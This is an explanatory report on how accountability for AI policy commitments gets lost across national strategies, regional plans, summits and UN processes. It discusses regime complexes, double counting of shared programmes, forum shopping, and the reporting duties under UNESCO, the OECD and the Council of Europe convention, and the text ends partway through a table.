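# Accountability gaps between national, regional and global AI initiatives

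## What accountability requires, and who runs AI initiatives at each level

Governments make promises about artificial intelligence (AI) in national strategies, regional plans, international summit declarations and United Nations (UN) processes. An accountability gap exists where a government or company has made such a promise and nobody has both the standing and the information to ask whether it followed through. Gaps open easily between the levels. For example, a minister signs a text at a summit abroad, a regional organisation writes something similar into its own plan, and any work that follows falls to a national agency that took no part in either.

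A white paper accompanying *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, lists some 40 examples of multilateral AI initiatives. An initiative can be any organised public programme, such as a strategy, declaration, treaty, fund or standing forum. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft study that sorts policy instruments into layers by how abstract they are. The number of layers it counted rose from eight in 2020 to 15 in 2025. Most of the people who met to discuss the study worried about what happens when nobody maps or coordinates this growth, and did not see the growth itself as the problem. In remarks summarised in the ITU report, Juha Heikkilä, the European Commission's adviser on AI, argued that trust depends on knowing how well governments put recommendations and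 regulations into practice, and that non-binding guidance needs this follow-up as much as legislation does.

### Accountability as a relationship

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, or reviewing body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to that body, the body can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday political use of the word, which is close to a compliment for government that is open, fair and responsive. Bovens wanted a narrower definition because critics were accusing the European Union (EU) of accountability deficits, and nobody could show that a deficit existed without first agreeing on what would count as accountability. Parliaments, courts, audit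 offices and professional associations can all serve as reviewing bodies. Interest groups and citizens' panels sometimes do, though they often lack any power to judge or punish.

The definition is useful because any one of its parts can be missing, and what remains is then something other than accountability. Without a reviewing body, it is transparency. A ministry that posts a progress page on its AI strategy has done something helpful, and an auditor may later use the page, but no particular body has to read it or respond. Without a duty to give an account, the actor chooses when to speak and about what, so a minister describing a successful AI skills programme at a summit need not mention the one that lapsed. The duty can be informal or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, so the absence of a law does not settle whether a duty exists. If a government provides figures without an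 explanation, parliament can see that the money left the treasury but not why the promised computing centre has no building. If nobody may question the account, it is a one-way statement. And if officials question a government for two days but never reach a judgement, it remains unclear whether the record was good enough.

Some scholars hold that accountability requires only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens argues that it also requires the possibility of a sanction, even if none is ever imposed, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He interprets this requirement broadly, however. He considers "sanction" too legal a word because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still obtain redress for people. Bad publicity and rewards both count as consequences. The reviewing body does not have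 to impose the consequence itself. For example, an audit office may expose waste, which leads parliament to put pressure on the minister, who then puts pressure on the agency.

This looser definition suits AI, where hardly any international body can penalise a government. Nearly every arrangement above the national level would fail a stricter definition, which would therefore not help distinguish the better ones from the worse. But if embarrassment is enough, the organisers of almost any public meeting can claim that it holds participants to account, so telling arrangements apart depends mostly on the other conditions.

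The first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets it up as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, with two co-chairs to write a summary. No clause obliges a state to report on its own conduct. A separate scientific panel of 40 experts supplies an annual report, which the resolution says must be "non-prescriptive". The panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought it would politicise the evidence. The Dialogue therefore has actors and an audience, but no duty to explain, no judgement and no consequences. This is hard to call a failure,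 since the Assembly never asked for more.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preparations for Geneva also drew over 1,500 written submissions. This is consultation, which Bovens distinguishes from accountability because it gathers opinions before a decision is made, whereas accountability looks back at what somebody did. The distinction is less clear in practice, since members of parliament can question a minister about positions taken at a European meeting and, in some cases, require the minister to defend them before leaving for Brussels. A parliament can therefore review a promise made abroad, provided it knows about the promise and chooses to ask.

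### The six parts of a reporting structure

Even a willing parliament needs material to work with. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes accountability as a matter of establishing facts and responsibility, applying standards to conduct, and having the capability to sanction. A reporting structure is the practical arrangement that makes this possible, and it has six parts:

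1. A commitment specific enough to check. "We will promote trustworthy AI" cannot fail; "we will open a national AI testing laboratory by June 2027" can.
2. A named reporter, so that the digital ministry and the science ministry cannot each suppose that the other is writing the report.
3. A common format, without which ten governments produce ten accounts that nobody can compare.
4. A deadline, because until a date has passed silence proves nothing.
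5. A recipient with a duty to take delivery of the report, which a website does not have.
6. A reviewer whose finding has some effect, whether on money, reputation, membership or the next round of promises.

Some parts of accountability matter more than others. A government can answer to its own parliament without a common reporting format. But if a commitment is vague, such as a promise to "promote" something, even a punctual report to an attentive reviewer cannot show whether anyone kept it.

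One case from the EU has most of the parts of accountability. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's two main standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. One harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. The request specified who would write the standards, what they would produce, when it was due and who would receive it, so anyone can establish exactly what was missed. But the consequence fell on the law's own timetable, because EU legislators gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the legal rules that depended on them.

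The UN General Assembly's resolution encourages UN agencies to draw on the work of the panel and the Dialogue, including by "reporting on progress and challenges in this field", but that passage sets no date or format for the reporting and names no recipient.

### Who acts at each level

At the national level, as of December 2026, three kinds of initiative matter most.

- National AI strategies set out what a government intends to fund, build or regulate, and they bind nobody until a legislature turns them into law.
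- Regulators apply statutes to companies and their decisions do bind, as with China's rules on labelling AI-generated content, which Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, places among the binding regulations.
- AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models, largely under voluntary agreements with developers, and write no binding rules.

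Regional organisations differ more from one another than the shared label suggests.

- The EU has the AI Act, a law that binds those who supply or use AI systems in its 27 member states and that takes full effect in August 2028.
- The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, has drawn up a convention on AI and human rights that will bind the states and organisations that ratify it, once it is in force.
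- The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, which recommends policies to its members and does not bind them.
- ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, publishes a guide to AI governance and ethics that is voluntary for governments and companies alike.

The global and cross-regional bodies are the most numerous, and their AI texts are almost all voluntary.

- The AI summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings that began in Britain in 2023 and reaches Geneva in June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026), end in non-binding declarations.
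- The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issues communiqués (agreed public texts, usually without legal force) and created the Hiroshima AI Process, whose code of conduct for AI developers is voluntary.
- The G20, which adds the large emerging economies, endorsed a set of AI principles in 2019 and returns to the subject in communiqués that do not bind.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, maintains widely copied but non-binding AI Principles and a database of policies from more than 80 countries.
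- UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which sets a global standard and is not binding either.
- The UN itself runs the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, both restricted to non-military AI and neither able to bind a state.
- A network of institutes from ten members, among them Kenya, Japan and the EU, works on methods for evaluating AI and makes no rules, as the UK AI Security Institute (2026) describes it.

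Two newer groupings reflect the rivalry between the United States and China. Washington leads Pax Silica, which covers supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It is based on a non-binding declaration and had 24 signatories after its summit in June 2026. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which would tentatively be based in Shanghai. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report that speakers at a policy dialogue that month saw it as more optics than clear commitments. None of these bodies has authority over the others, an arrangement scholars call a regime complex.

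The Council of Europe convention is the obvious candidate for a binding text with a reach beyond one region, since Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the United States have all signed it. But in late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. According to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and then a wait of at least three months, so the convention still binds nobody in December 2026.

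### Law and promise, compliance and effectiveness

An authority can enforce the obligations in a binding law, but not the expectations that a political promise creates. A company that sells a prohibited AI system in the EU breaks the AI Act and risks a penalty. In contrast, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which closed the AI summit of February 2026, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it. A government that ignores the declaration breaks no law, and it would be hard to identify what that government had failed to do.

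A binding text does not always bring more accountability than a voluntary promise. Csernatoni judged in 2024 that the Council of Europe convention lacks a robust mechanism for compliance reporting and enforcement, so a state could one day be bound by it and seldom have to explain itself. A voluntary pledge may produce more explanation if it has a deadline, someone reads what is reported, and failure would be embarrassing. Legislators can also postpone legal deadlines, which the companies governed by the law cannot do. A 2026 amendment delayed the AI Act's obligations for many high-risk systems by 16 months.

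Compliance and effectiveness are just as easy to confuse. Compliance is the degree to which an actor did what its commitment says. Effectiveness is the degree to which the commitment changed behaviour or solved the problem, compared with what would have happened without it. For example, an American executive order of June 2026 invites developers of the most capable AI models to give the federal government access for up to 30 days before release. Suppose a developer agrees and complies perfectly, handing over every new model on time. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues point out that the framework gives no purpose for evaluation in those 30 days, beyond establishing whether a model falls under the order. If nobody tests the model, it goes on sale just as it would have without the commitment, which has made no one safer. A second developer might comply poorly, handing over only half its models, and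 those late, but the commitment would still have some effect if government testers found a serious flaw in one of them and the developer repaired it.

Reviewers can check compliance by comparing the text of a commitment with a record of what the actor did. To judge effectiveness, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the commitment, which nobody can observe. Compliance is therefore easier to score, and a government that wants a good score does best to promise what it already planned to do.

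## How responsibility is lost between parallel initiatives

When a government makes much the same promise in its national strategy, in a regional plan and at a summit, three bodies each hold part of the record of what it did, and none of them can instruct the others. Political scientists call such arrangements regime complexes and were studying them well before governments began writing AI strategies. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in 2004 in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, which examines the international rules on who owns plant genes.

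### Regime complexes

Raustiala and Victor found that five agreements and organisations each governed part of the field of plant genetic resources: a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's food and agriculture agency, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property and the biodiversity convention. Their rules overlapped, but their memberships differed, and a decision in one forum neither extended to the others nor overrode them. In any such arrangement, Raustiala and Victor expected existing rules to constrain new ones, governments to seek out the forum most favourable to them, and rules to contradict one another where they met. They also expected diplomats to agree on broad language and leave its meaning to those who carry it out, because nobody can synchronise several negotiations.

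That last expectation affects accountability most directly, because the forum accepts a broadly worded promise and a ministry far away later decides exactly what it means.

Robert Keohane and Victor took a more favourable view in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), arguing that a loose set of narrower institutions can do better than any single regime governments would realistically agree to, provided it meets certain standards, including accountability. In *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (2018), Karen Alter and Raustiala treated the regime complex as the characteristic form of international cooperation in this century.

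The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea of a regime complex to AI and mostly welcomes it, but warns that without a lead institution, initiatives can leave gaps, duplicate one another and make it harder to hold governments accountable. This can happen in several ways, which do not all have the same remedy.

### Promises without an owner

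In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of saying who is responsible for an outcome when many officials contribute to it. Promises made by groups of governments have the same problem. According to Tanner and colleagues' account of the summer 2026 summits, the G7 leaders, meeting in Évian, France, that June, committed to moving from isolated national rules on children's online safety towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies. No government can harmonise rules alone, so if the rules still clash in 2028, each of the seven can say that it was ready to move and the others were not. A promise by each government to publish a comparison of its own rules with the others' by a fixed date would have been less impressive but much easier to check.

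Responsibility can also become unclear within one government when several agencies share a task. The American executive order on access to AI models before release gives the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has only a consultative role, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with five leading developers to evaluate their models. Tanner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the new access arrangement will connect to those evaluations or run in parallel. If a dangerous model went on sale untested, responsibility would be divided among the three lead agencies, and NIST could say that it was only consulted, even though it has the testers.

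### Figures that nobody can add up

Even a promise with a clear owner is hard to track if each body measures it differently. In April 2026, officials and researchers met to discuss mapping AI policy instruments. Tanner and colleagues, who summarised the meeting, report that requirements differ between jurisdictions in terminology, definitions and scope. Participants asked for common definitions of AI incidents that separate near misses from failures. Otherwise, a country that counts both will seem to have more trouble with AI than one that counts only failures, even if their systems behave identically.

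The public reporting provisions of SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, cover four categories of risk. Even within one country, it took deliberate effort for California and New York to coordinate their definitions of an incident, which they did because diverging methods could prevent meaningful comparison. The OECD already has a classification of incidents that others could adopt, so a shortage of definitions is less of a problem than individual governments' lack of any reason to prefer someone else's.

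Several bodies can also take credit for the same action. In October 2025 China opened its third Workshop on AI Capacity Building in Beijing. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by China Daily (2025), presented it as a step to implement both a UN General Assembly resolution and China's own action plan on the subject. One workshop can legitimately serve both commitments, but adding up the results reported under each would count it twice.

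### An invented example: one training programme, three records

Suppose a country pledges to train 10,000 officials to use AI, and enters the pledge in its national strategy, a regional plan and a summit declaration. It trains 6,000 people and correctly reports that figure to the body responsible for each. An analyst who adds the three records together will count 18,000 people trained instead of 6,000.

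| Record | Officials pledged | Officials trained |
|---|---:|---:|
| National strategy | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Regional plan | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Summit declaration | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| Sum of the three records | 30,000 | 18,000 |
| What happened | 10,000 | 6,000 |

The total of 18,000 trained officials is 12,000 too high, even though nobody has lied. The error is easy to miss because the completion rate is still correct. Both 18,000 out of 30,000 and the true figure of 6,000 out of 10,000 are 60%.

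Adding a second country distorts the rate. Suppose it also pledged to train 10,000 people, entered the pledge in only one record and trained 1,000. The combined records show 19,000 trained out of 40,000, or 47.5%, but the two countries actually trained 7,000 out of 20,000, or 35%. The combined rate is too high because the first country, which trained a larger share of its pledge, signed more documents and is counted three times.

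There is a less charitable reading of the same records. Perhaps the country made three separate pledges, for 30,000 officials in all, and offered the same 6,000 people as delivery on each. It would then have kept a fifth of its word instead of three-fifths. The totals fit both stories equally well. A few shared fields would settle the matter:

| Shared field | Entry in the example | Question it settles |
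|---|---|---|
| Commitment number, repeated wherever the promise appears | Training pledge 1 | Is this one pledge of 10,000 or three? |
| Activity number | Civil service AI course, 2026–27 | Do the three reports describe the same people? |
| Unit and definition | Individuals who completed a 20-hour course | Does 6,000 mean people, enrolments or certificates? |
| Period | January 2026 to December 2027 | Do the reports cover the same months? |
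| Responsible office | National civil service academy | Who explains the missing 4,000? |

The commitment number and the activity number together remove the double counting. Both are needed because a government can word its pledges slightly differently in each forum and give them different commitment numbers. Only the activity number then shows that they all refer to the same course. The unit and the period make the figure of 6,000 comparable with another country's. Naming the responsible office addresses the problem of many hands. The three bodies do not need to agree on what officials should learn about AI, but someone has to issue the numbers.

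### Choosing a forum

The governments discussed so far have acted in good faith, but a government can also choose where to make a promise based on who will ask about it later. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons about AI in the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They describe several kinds of forum shopping: moving an issue to another venue, abandoning an organisation, creating a new one, and working in several at once so that they compete. One motive they list is placating constituents by shifting an issue to a "toothless forum". Voters see the minister act, but nobody at the new forum has the power to ask about the results.

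Governments and campaigners sometimes try to move an issue to another forum to get stronger rules. Developed states resisted efforts to address intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body and pushed the subject first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, whose rules have far more force. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, frustrated by slow talks under a UN weapons convention, threatened to take the issue elsewhere to get a stricter rule, as earlier campaigners had done to get a ban on landmines. Power matters more than motive in whether such moves succeed, since the United States led most of the successful ones.

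Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. After the United States vetoed it at the G7 the following year, negotiations moved to the OECD. Companies also choose between forums. Leading AI firms joined the OECD's expert group but, as far as Cihon and colleagues could tell, gave less priority to the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

Whatever their motive, participants who move to a new forum interrupt the record of what they promised. The promise is still on file in the old forum, but the people who made it are no longer focused there, and they usually begin a new text without any interest in the old one.

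### Reporting to every forum

Small administrations have less freedom to choose among initiatives, because they can rarely risk being absent. Togo belongs to the UN, the African Union and the AI for Good Global Commission, a group of some 44 leaders, UN officials and company executives that first met in Geneva in July 2026. On 31 July, Togo's digital minister signed the agreement establishing China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Fudan University (2026). Within two weeks that month, governments could attend the UN's Global Dialogue, the AI for Good summit and a week-long forum on the information society, all in Geneva, and then a conference on AI governance in Shanghai. The information society forum was also working on revised indicators and a new two-year reporting cycle.

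Environmental officials have already faced hundreds of overlapping agreements, a condition that lawyers call "treaty congestion". Cihon and colleagues list its burdens as travel to different forums, monitoring and reporting for each, and secretariats that duplicate one another's work. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants at the April 2026 meeting made a similar complaint about AI. They said that people put their energy into reconciling overlapping obligations instead of improving what they do, and that small organisations and public bodies that adopt AI suffer most. This is the judgement of people in the field, none of whom had measured the time involved.

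The burden of reporting to three bodies could reduce accountability. An official with little time may copy the same paragraph into all three templates, or fill in only the one that a donor reads. The bodies then receive identical reports or blank ones, and they cannot tell whether a blank means that a commitment was broken or only that nobody filled in the template. A single report that all three accepted would reduce the official's work and be more useful to reviewers.

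### Gaps between mandates

No body covers some subjects because each level leaves them to another, though overlap draws more complaints. Military AI is the clearest example. The UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel exclude it, the Council of Europe's convention leaves out national defence, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Each exclusion is reasonable on its own, because governments have always kept close control over defence and have other places to discuss it.

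The main international talks on military AI concern autonomous weapons. They are slow and do not cover every military use of AI. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues listed AI-assisted cyberwarfare among the problems that international law did not clearly cover. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons while opening the Global Dialogue, a forum that has no authority over them. Much of the remaining oversight is national. On 5 June 2026, for instance, a US presidential memorandum ordered the Defense Department to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

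Mandates can also expire at different times. The UN's scientific panel has a three-year remit, and governments are supposed to discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, it will meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. The panel could then produce a report that governments have no session to discuss.

### The case for many bodies

Several writers have proposed a single world organisation for AI, which would seem to solve most of these problems, but there is a good case against it. Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* takes the bluntest position, that fragmentation "is not a failure" and that companies should learn to work with it. It argues that the important decisions about AI will be made where hospitals, banks and city governments use it, rather than at summits.

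The Carnegie Endowment gives institutional reasons for having separate AI initiatives. AI governance has to make progress on several fronts at once, including scientific understanding, access to the technology and military use, and a division of labour suits this better than one agency responsible for everything. Separate forums can admit different members, so some can be open to every state and others only to a few states with the relevant technology or shared values. Governments can also start with voluntary texts while a treaty is still years away.

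An AI agreement that took as long as some past international agreements would address systems that nobody uses any more. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, according to Cihon and colleagues. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, but the round of trade talks that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months.

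Central bodies can be brittle too. Lobbyists need to capture only one institution, and its public failure could discredit later attempts. A central body that survives without working may be worse still, because it blocks a better one. A decentralised system would fail in the same way only if all its institutions failed at once. This protection has a weakness, since only powerful states and companies can send people to every forum.

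Any agreement has to trade the number of its members against the strictness of its rules. This would be especially difficult for a global body because the states that lead in AI are among those least inclined to accept strict rules. Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. Smaller arrangements let states that disagree on some issues cooperate on others. Some observers credit an American-led Asia-Pacific partnership with getting non-binding climate commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

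Having many separate bodies also allows more approaches to be tried. Singapore releases free toolkits for testing AI systems and runs a scheme that matches companies with outside testers. Strong demand led it to add a programme to accredit the testers. Tanner and colleagues present this as an approach that needed no new legislation. It also needed no global vote, and if every government had first harmonised its testing rules, the result might well have been the weakest version that all could accept.

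Some order may emerge without anyone imposing it. *Mapping global AI governance* describes an AI regime that is fragmented but gravitates around the OECD, whose expertise and definitions others respect. Trade followed a similar path, as a collection of agreements came together over decades in the World Trade Organization.

### Whether that case excuses the missing records

These arguments are persuasive against having one organisation govern AI, but most of them also count against having many organisations keep records that nobody can combine.

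Those who favour experimentation expect governments to learn from one another's experience, which they can do only if they can find out what happened. If ten countries try ten ways of training officials and each defines a trained official differently, nobody can say which worked. Cihon and colleagues, who were undecided between one body and many, recommended regular monitoring of the AI regime complex for this sort of reason. They wanted researchers to track whether the different bodies' rules conflict, and whether the bodies coordinate and fill gaps of their own accord. They suggested surveys of experts, analysis of the links between institutions and automated comparison of texts, with the OECD's AI policy observatory or the board of UN agency heads reviewing the results. Such monitoring would show how well institutions fit together, but a reporting structure would still be needed to show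 whether Togo or Germany had done what it promised.

Whether commitments survive the failure of an initiative also depends on records. If a summit series ends, its commitments survive only where another body has a copy it can use.

Disagreement is the hardest part to answer. States with opposed views on AI will not agree on what counts as success, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's organisation assess its work. This is a sound reason for separate goals and separate judges, but it does not explain why two records of the same training course should carry different numbers. One participant in the April meeting argued that systems need to be interoperable at the level where they exchange information and agree on what words mean, while laws and organisations need only be compatible, so that different rules can exist side by side. The five shared fields in the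 invented example belong to the level that needs to be interoperable.

The remaining objection is that robust monitoring is expensive and can add burdens without providing the intended protection. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, treats centralisation and monitoring as separate choices, each with its own drawbacks, so a system can in principle be decentralised and closely monitored. He also cautions that such choices tend to come in bundles, because some combinations are politically easier than others.

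### Rival forums in 2026

In 2026, the United States and China each assembled a group of partners, while the UN tried to keep all countries in the same talks.

The American group, Pax Silica, held a summit in Washington in June that produced a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth, signed by the United States and 34 other countries. The State Department then offered between $1 million and $50 million for each of three projects. The first is a platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, which will begin as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs. Several people at the July policy dialogue that Tanner and colleagues summarised questioned what Pax Silica has to offer, since it has no public framework or roadmap. Without one, outsiders cannot check its results against a plan.

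China's group, WAICO, is more formal. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with ten African and twelve Asian states, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (2026). Speakers at the July dialogue described African participation as thin, which is hard to reconcile with ten of the 29 signatories being African. More countries signed later in July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania. By mid-November WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Economic Daily's *In Global AI Governance, Action Is What Counts* (2026), a Chinese commentary. But China's government was still speaking that month of getting WAICO up and running.

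The commentary presents WAICO as a response to governance that is badly fragmented and gives developing countries too little say. The complaint about developing countries has merit. But a new organisation adds to the fragmentation unless it takes over the work of existing bodies, and China has no such plan. China says it supports the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance (China Daily, 2026).

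An evasive government looking for the least demanding forum would have trouble choosing between WAICO, Pax Silica and the UN's Dialogue. Joining WAICO will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others, according to Sun and Zhou (2026), in Xinhua's *World AI Cooperation Organization to Focus on Three Areas of Work*. They list the agreement's contents as purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership, with no mention of reports by members, although the list may not be complete. Neither Pax Silica nor the Dialogue requires anyone to report.

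Some governments work with more than one camp. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June, signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and has a seat on the AI for Good commission. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at Cambridge, describes ASEAN as dealing with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once, with "participation without adoption". This is sensible diplomacy for countries that depend on both the United States and China, but it means several organisations may record the same programme without comparing their records.

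Responsibility is most likely to be lost in training programmes. WAICO's first priority is to build AI capacity in developing countries, partly by training people. Sun and Zhou report that it also intends to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital policy that governments will review in May 2027. A course for officials in Laos, one of WAICO's founding members, could count towards WAICO's work, China's action plan, the UN review and the Laotian government's own targets.

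One speaker in July thought the UN's most plausible role was as the "conductor of an orchestra", coordinating existing institutions without writing new frameworks. The UN is the only one of the three forums to which the United States, China and Kazakhstan all belong, so it is the natural place to keep a common list of who promised what. Participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much of substance in the autumn unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific issues. The Standard reported that the two governments had agreed in May to start their own AI dialogue. They can question each other there, but no other government is in a position to question them.

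## What governments must already report about AI

States have accepted a duty to report on AI under two instruments. UNESCO's 194 member states must report to the organisation on what they have done to implement its Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. States that join the Council of Europe's AI convention will have to report to one another once it is in force. The OECD gathers a great deal of information but does not require national reports, and neither do the UN's own AI processes. The G7's Hiroshima Process also produces reports, but companies write them.

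### UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO's members adopted the Recommendation on 23 November 2021. It was the first multilateral agreement on AI ethics, according to ITU. It commits members to principles such as human rights, transparency and fairness. Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's head, said the organisation would ask members to "report regularly on their progress and practices", quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*.

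Governments don't have to follow a UNESCO recommendation, but UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, obliges members to report on the action they have taken on one. The General Conference, in which every member has a seat, decides when the reports are due. A government may therefore lawfully ignore the Recommendation, but it must report that it has done so. This reporting duty is more than the UN General Assembly has asked of governments.

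The weakness is in how the reports are handled. The constitution lets the General Conference consider the reports or analytical summaries of them. A summary might record that most members have begun to regulate facial recognition without showing whether Brazil has. No independent body checks what governments write. Members that fall too far behind on their dues lose their vote, but a missing report carries no such penalty. It is unclear how many of the 194 have reported on the AI Recommendation. A list of names would be more useful than a total, since a parliament wants to know whether its own government has reported.

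A country's duty to report also ends when it leaves UNESCO. The United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, gave notice in July 2025 that it would leave at the end of December 2026.

UNESCO's other instrument is the Readiness Assessment Methodology, a long questionnaire about a country's laws, institutions, skills, economy and infrastructure. Governments that choose to take part complete it with UNESCO's help and receive a diagnosis and recommendations. When a UN consultation on AI and data for science asked UNESCO what obstacles it had met, UNESCO reported what member states had found through these assessments.

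Governments are probably more candid in a readiness assessment than in a progress report. A government that hopes for help has a reason to admit that its regulator employs nobody who understands machine learning, but it has a reason to leave this out when its performance is under review. However, a readiness assessment establishes what a country lacks, regardless of what its government has promised, and a single assessment is only a baseline. The country could show progress by repeating the assessment a few years later and publishing both results.

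### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's AI Principles are also a recommendation that members do not have to follow. Here the duty to report falls on the OECD itself. One of its committees must monitor how governments are carrying out the Principles and report to the OECD Council, where the member governments sit.

The committee's first such review came in 2024, five years after the Council adopted the Principles. According to the OECD, it was meant to take stock of developments over those five years, assess whether the Principles were still relevant and identify possible next steps. It therefore examined the text at least as much as the governments, and no government had to explain its own shortfalls. In May 2024, ministers revised the Principles to reflect generative AI and other developments, and the OECD says they based the revision on the review.

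Two earlier OECD stocktakes looked more closely at what governments were doing. The first drew on expert meetings held between February 2020 and April 2021 and a database of national policies to identify good practices and trends. The second, four years after adoption, covered initiatives that countries had reported to the OECD by May 2023, and described which bodies oversee national AI strategies and how governments evaluate them. The second comes close to a progress report, but it will contain few abandoned programmes because it relies on what governments choose to report.

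Between reviews, the main record is the OECD's policy database, the policy navigator. Officials serving as national contact points can add entries, and OECD analysts can revise them. One entry, *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes the UNESCO text. A contact point added it on 11 May 2026, four and a half years after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation, and an analyst updated it six days later. The entry may have replaced an older one. If not, the navigator lacked one of the best-known texts in the field for years, and the absence of an obscure national programme is very weak evidence that the programme does not exist.

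Outside trackers can make membership of an organisation look like implementation of its principles. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* names 38 "implementers", including Canada, Switzerland and the United States. The list matches the OECD's membership when the Principles were revised in 2024, so it is not evidence that any of these countries has implemented them.

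### The Council of Europe's convention

Article 24 of the Council of Europe's convention sets the most explicit reporting duty of the three. Each party must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and "periodically thereafter", with no fixed interval. The report must describe what the party does to apply the convention to public authorities and companies acting on their behalf, and to address the risks that other private companies create.

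Governments have some choice in how they deal with those other companies, and their approaches already differ. According to declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, the EU will rely on its AI Act, Norway will apply the convention's own principles and obligations to private actors, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". Their reports could all be accurate and still be hard to compare. A good common format would help, but the convention leaves that to the Conference, which must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force. A single government could insist on a short form with easy questions.

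The Conference will consist of representatives of the parties, so governments will examine one another. The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) shows that this supervision could be light. The Conference has no timetable for meetings. Its recommendations are not binding, although parties should take them into account in good faith. It can help settle disputes, but only in a consultative capacity. It may restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law, but the convention has no comparable measure for a state that submits a poor report or none.

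While the convention was still a draft, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) expected that reporting, peer pressure and the Conference's evolving interpretation would "foster advances over time". That may be right, but peer pressure works only if officials read each other's reports and are prepared to embarrass a friendly government, and the convention doesn't ensure either. The provision for public hearings may help more, since campaigners have less reason to avoid embarrassing governments.

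Article 26, on oversight within each country, may prove more important than the Conference. It requires each party to set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. Such a body works all year and can deal directly with the ministry concerned. How independent it will be is harder to predict, because the explanatory report allows governments to use existing bodies, including oversight functions within government, as long as these keep a sufficient distance from those they oversee.

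None of this applies yet, because the convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and Albania signed it in June, but the Council of Europe had announced no further signatures or ratifications by late November. Fifteen Council of Europe members have signed. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately, so a single EU report may have to cover all of them.

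Even if the last of the four missing ratifications arrived in December 2026, reports would be a long way off:

| Step | Latest date if the fifth ratification came in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Convention enters into force | 1 April 2027 |
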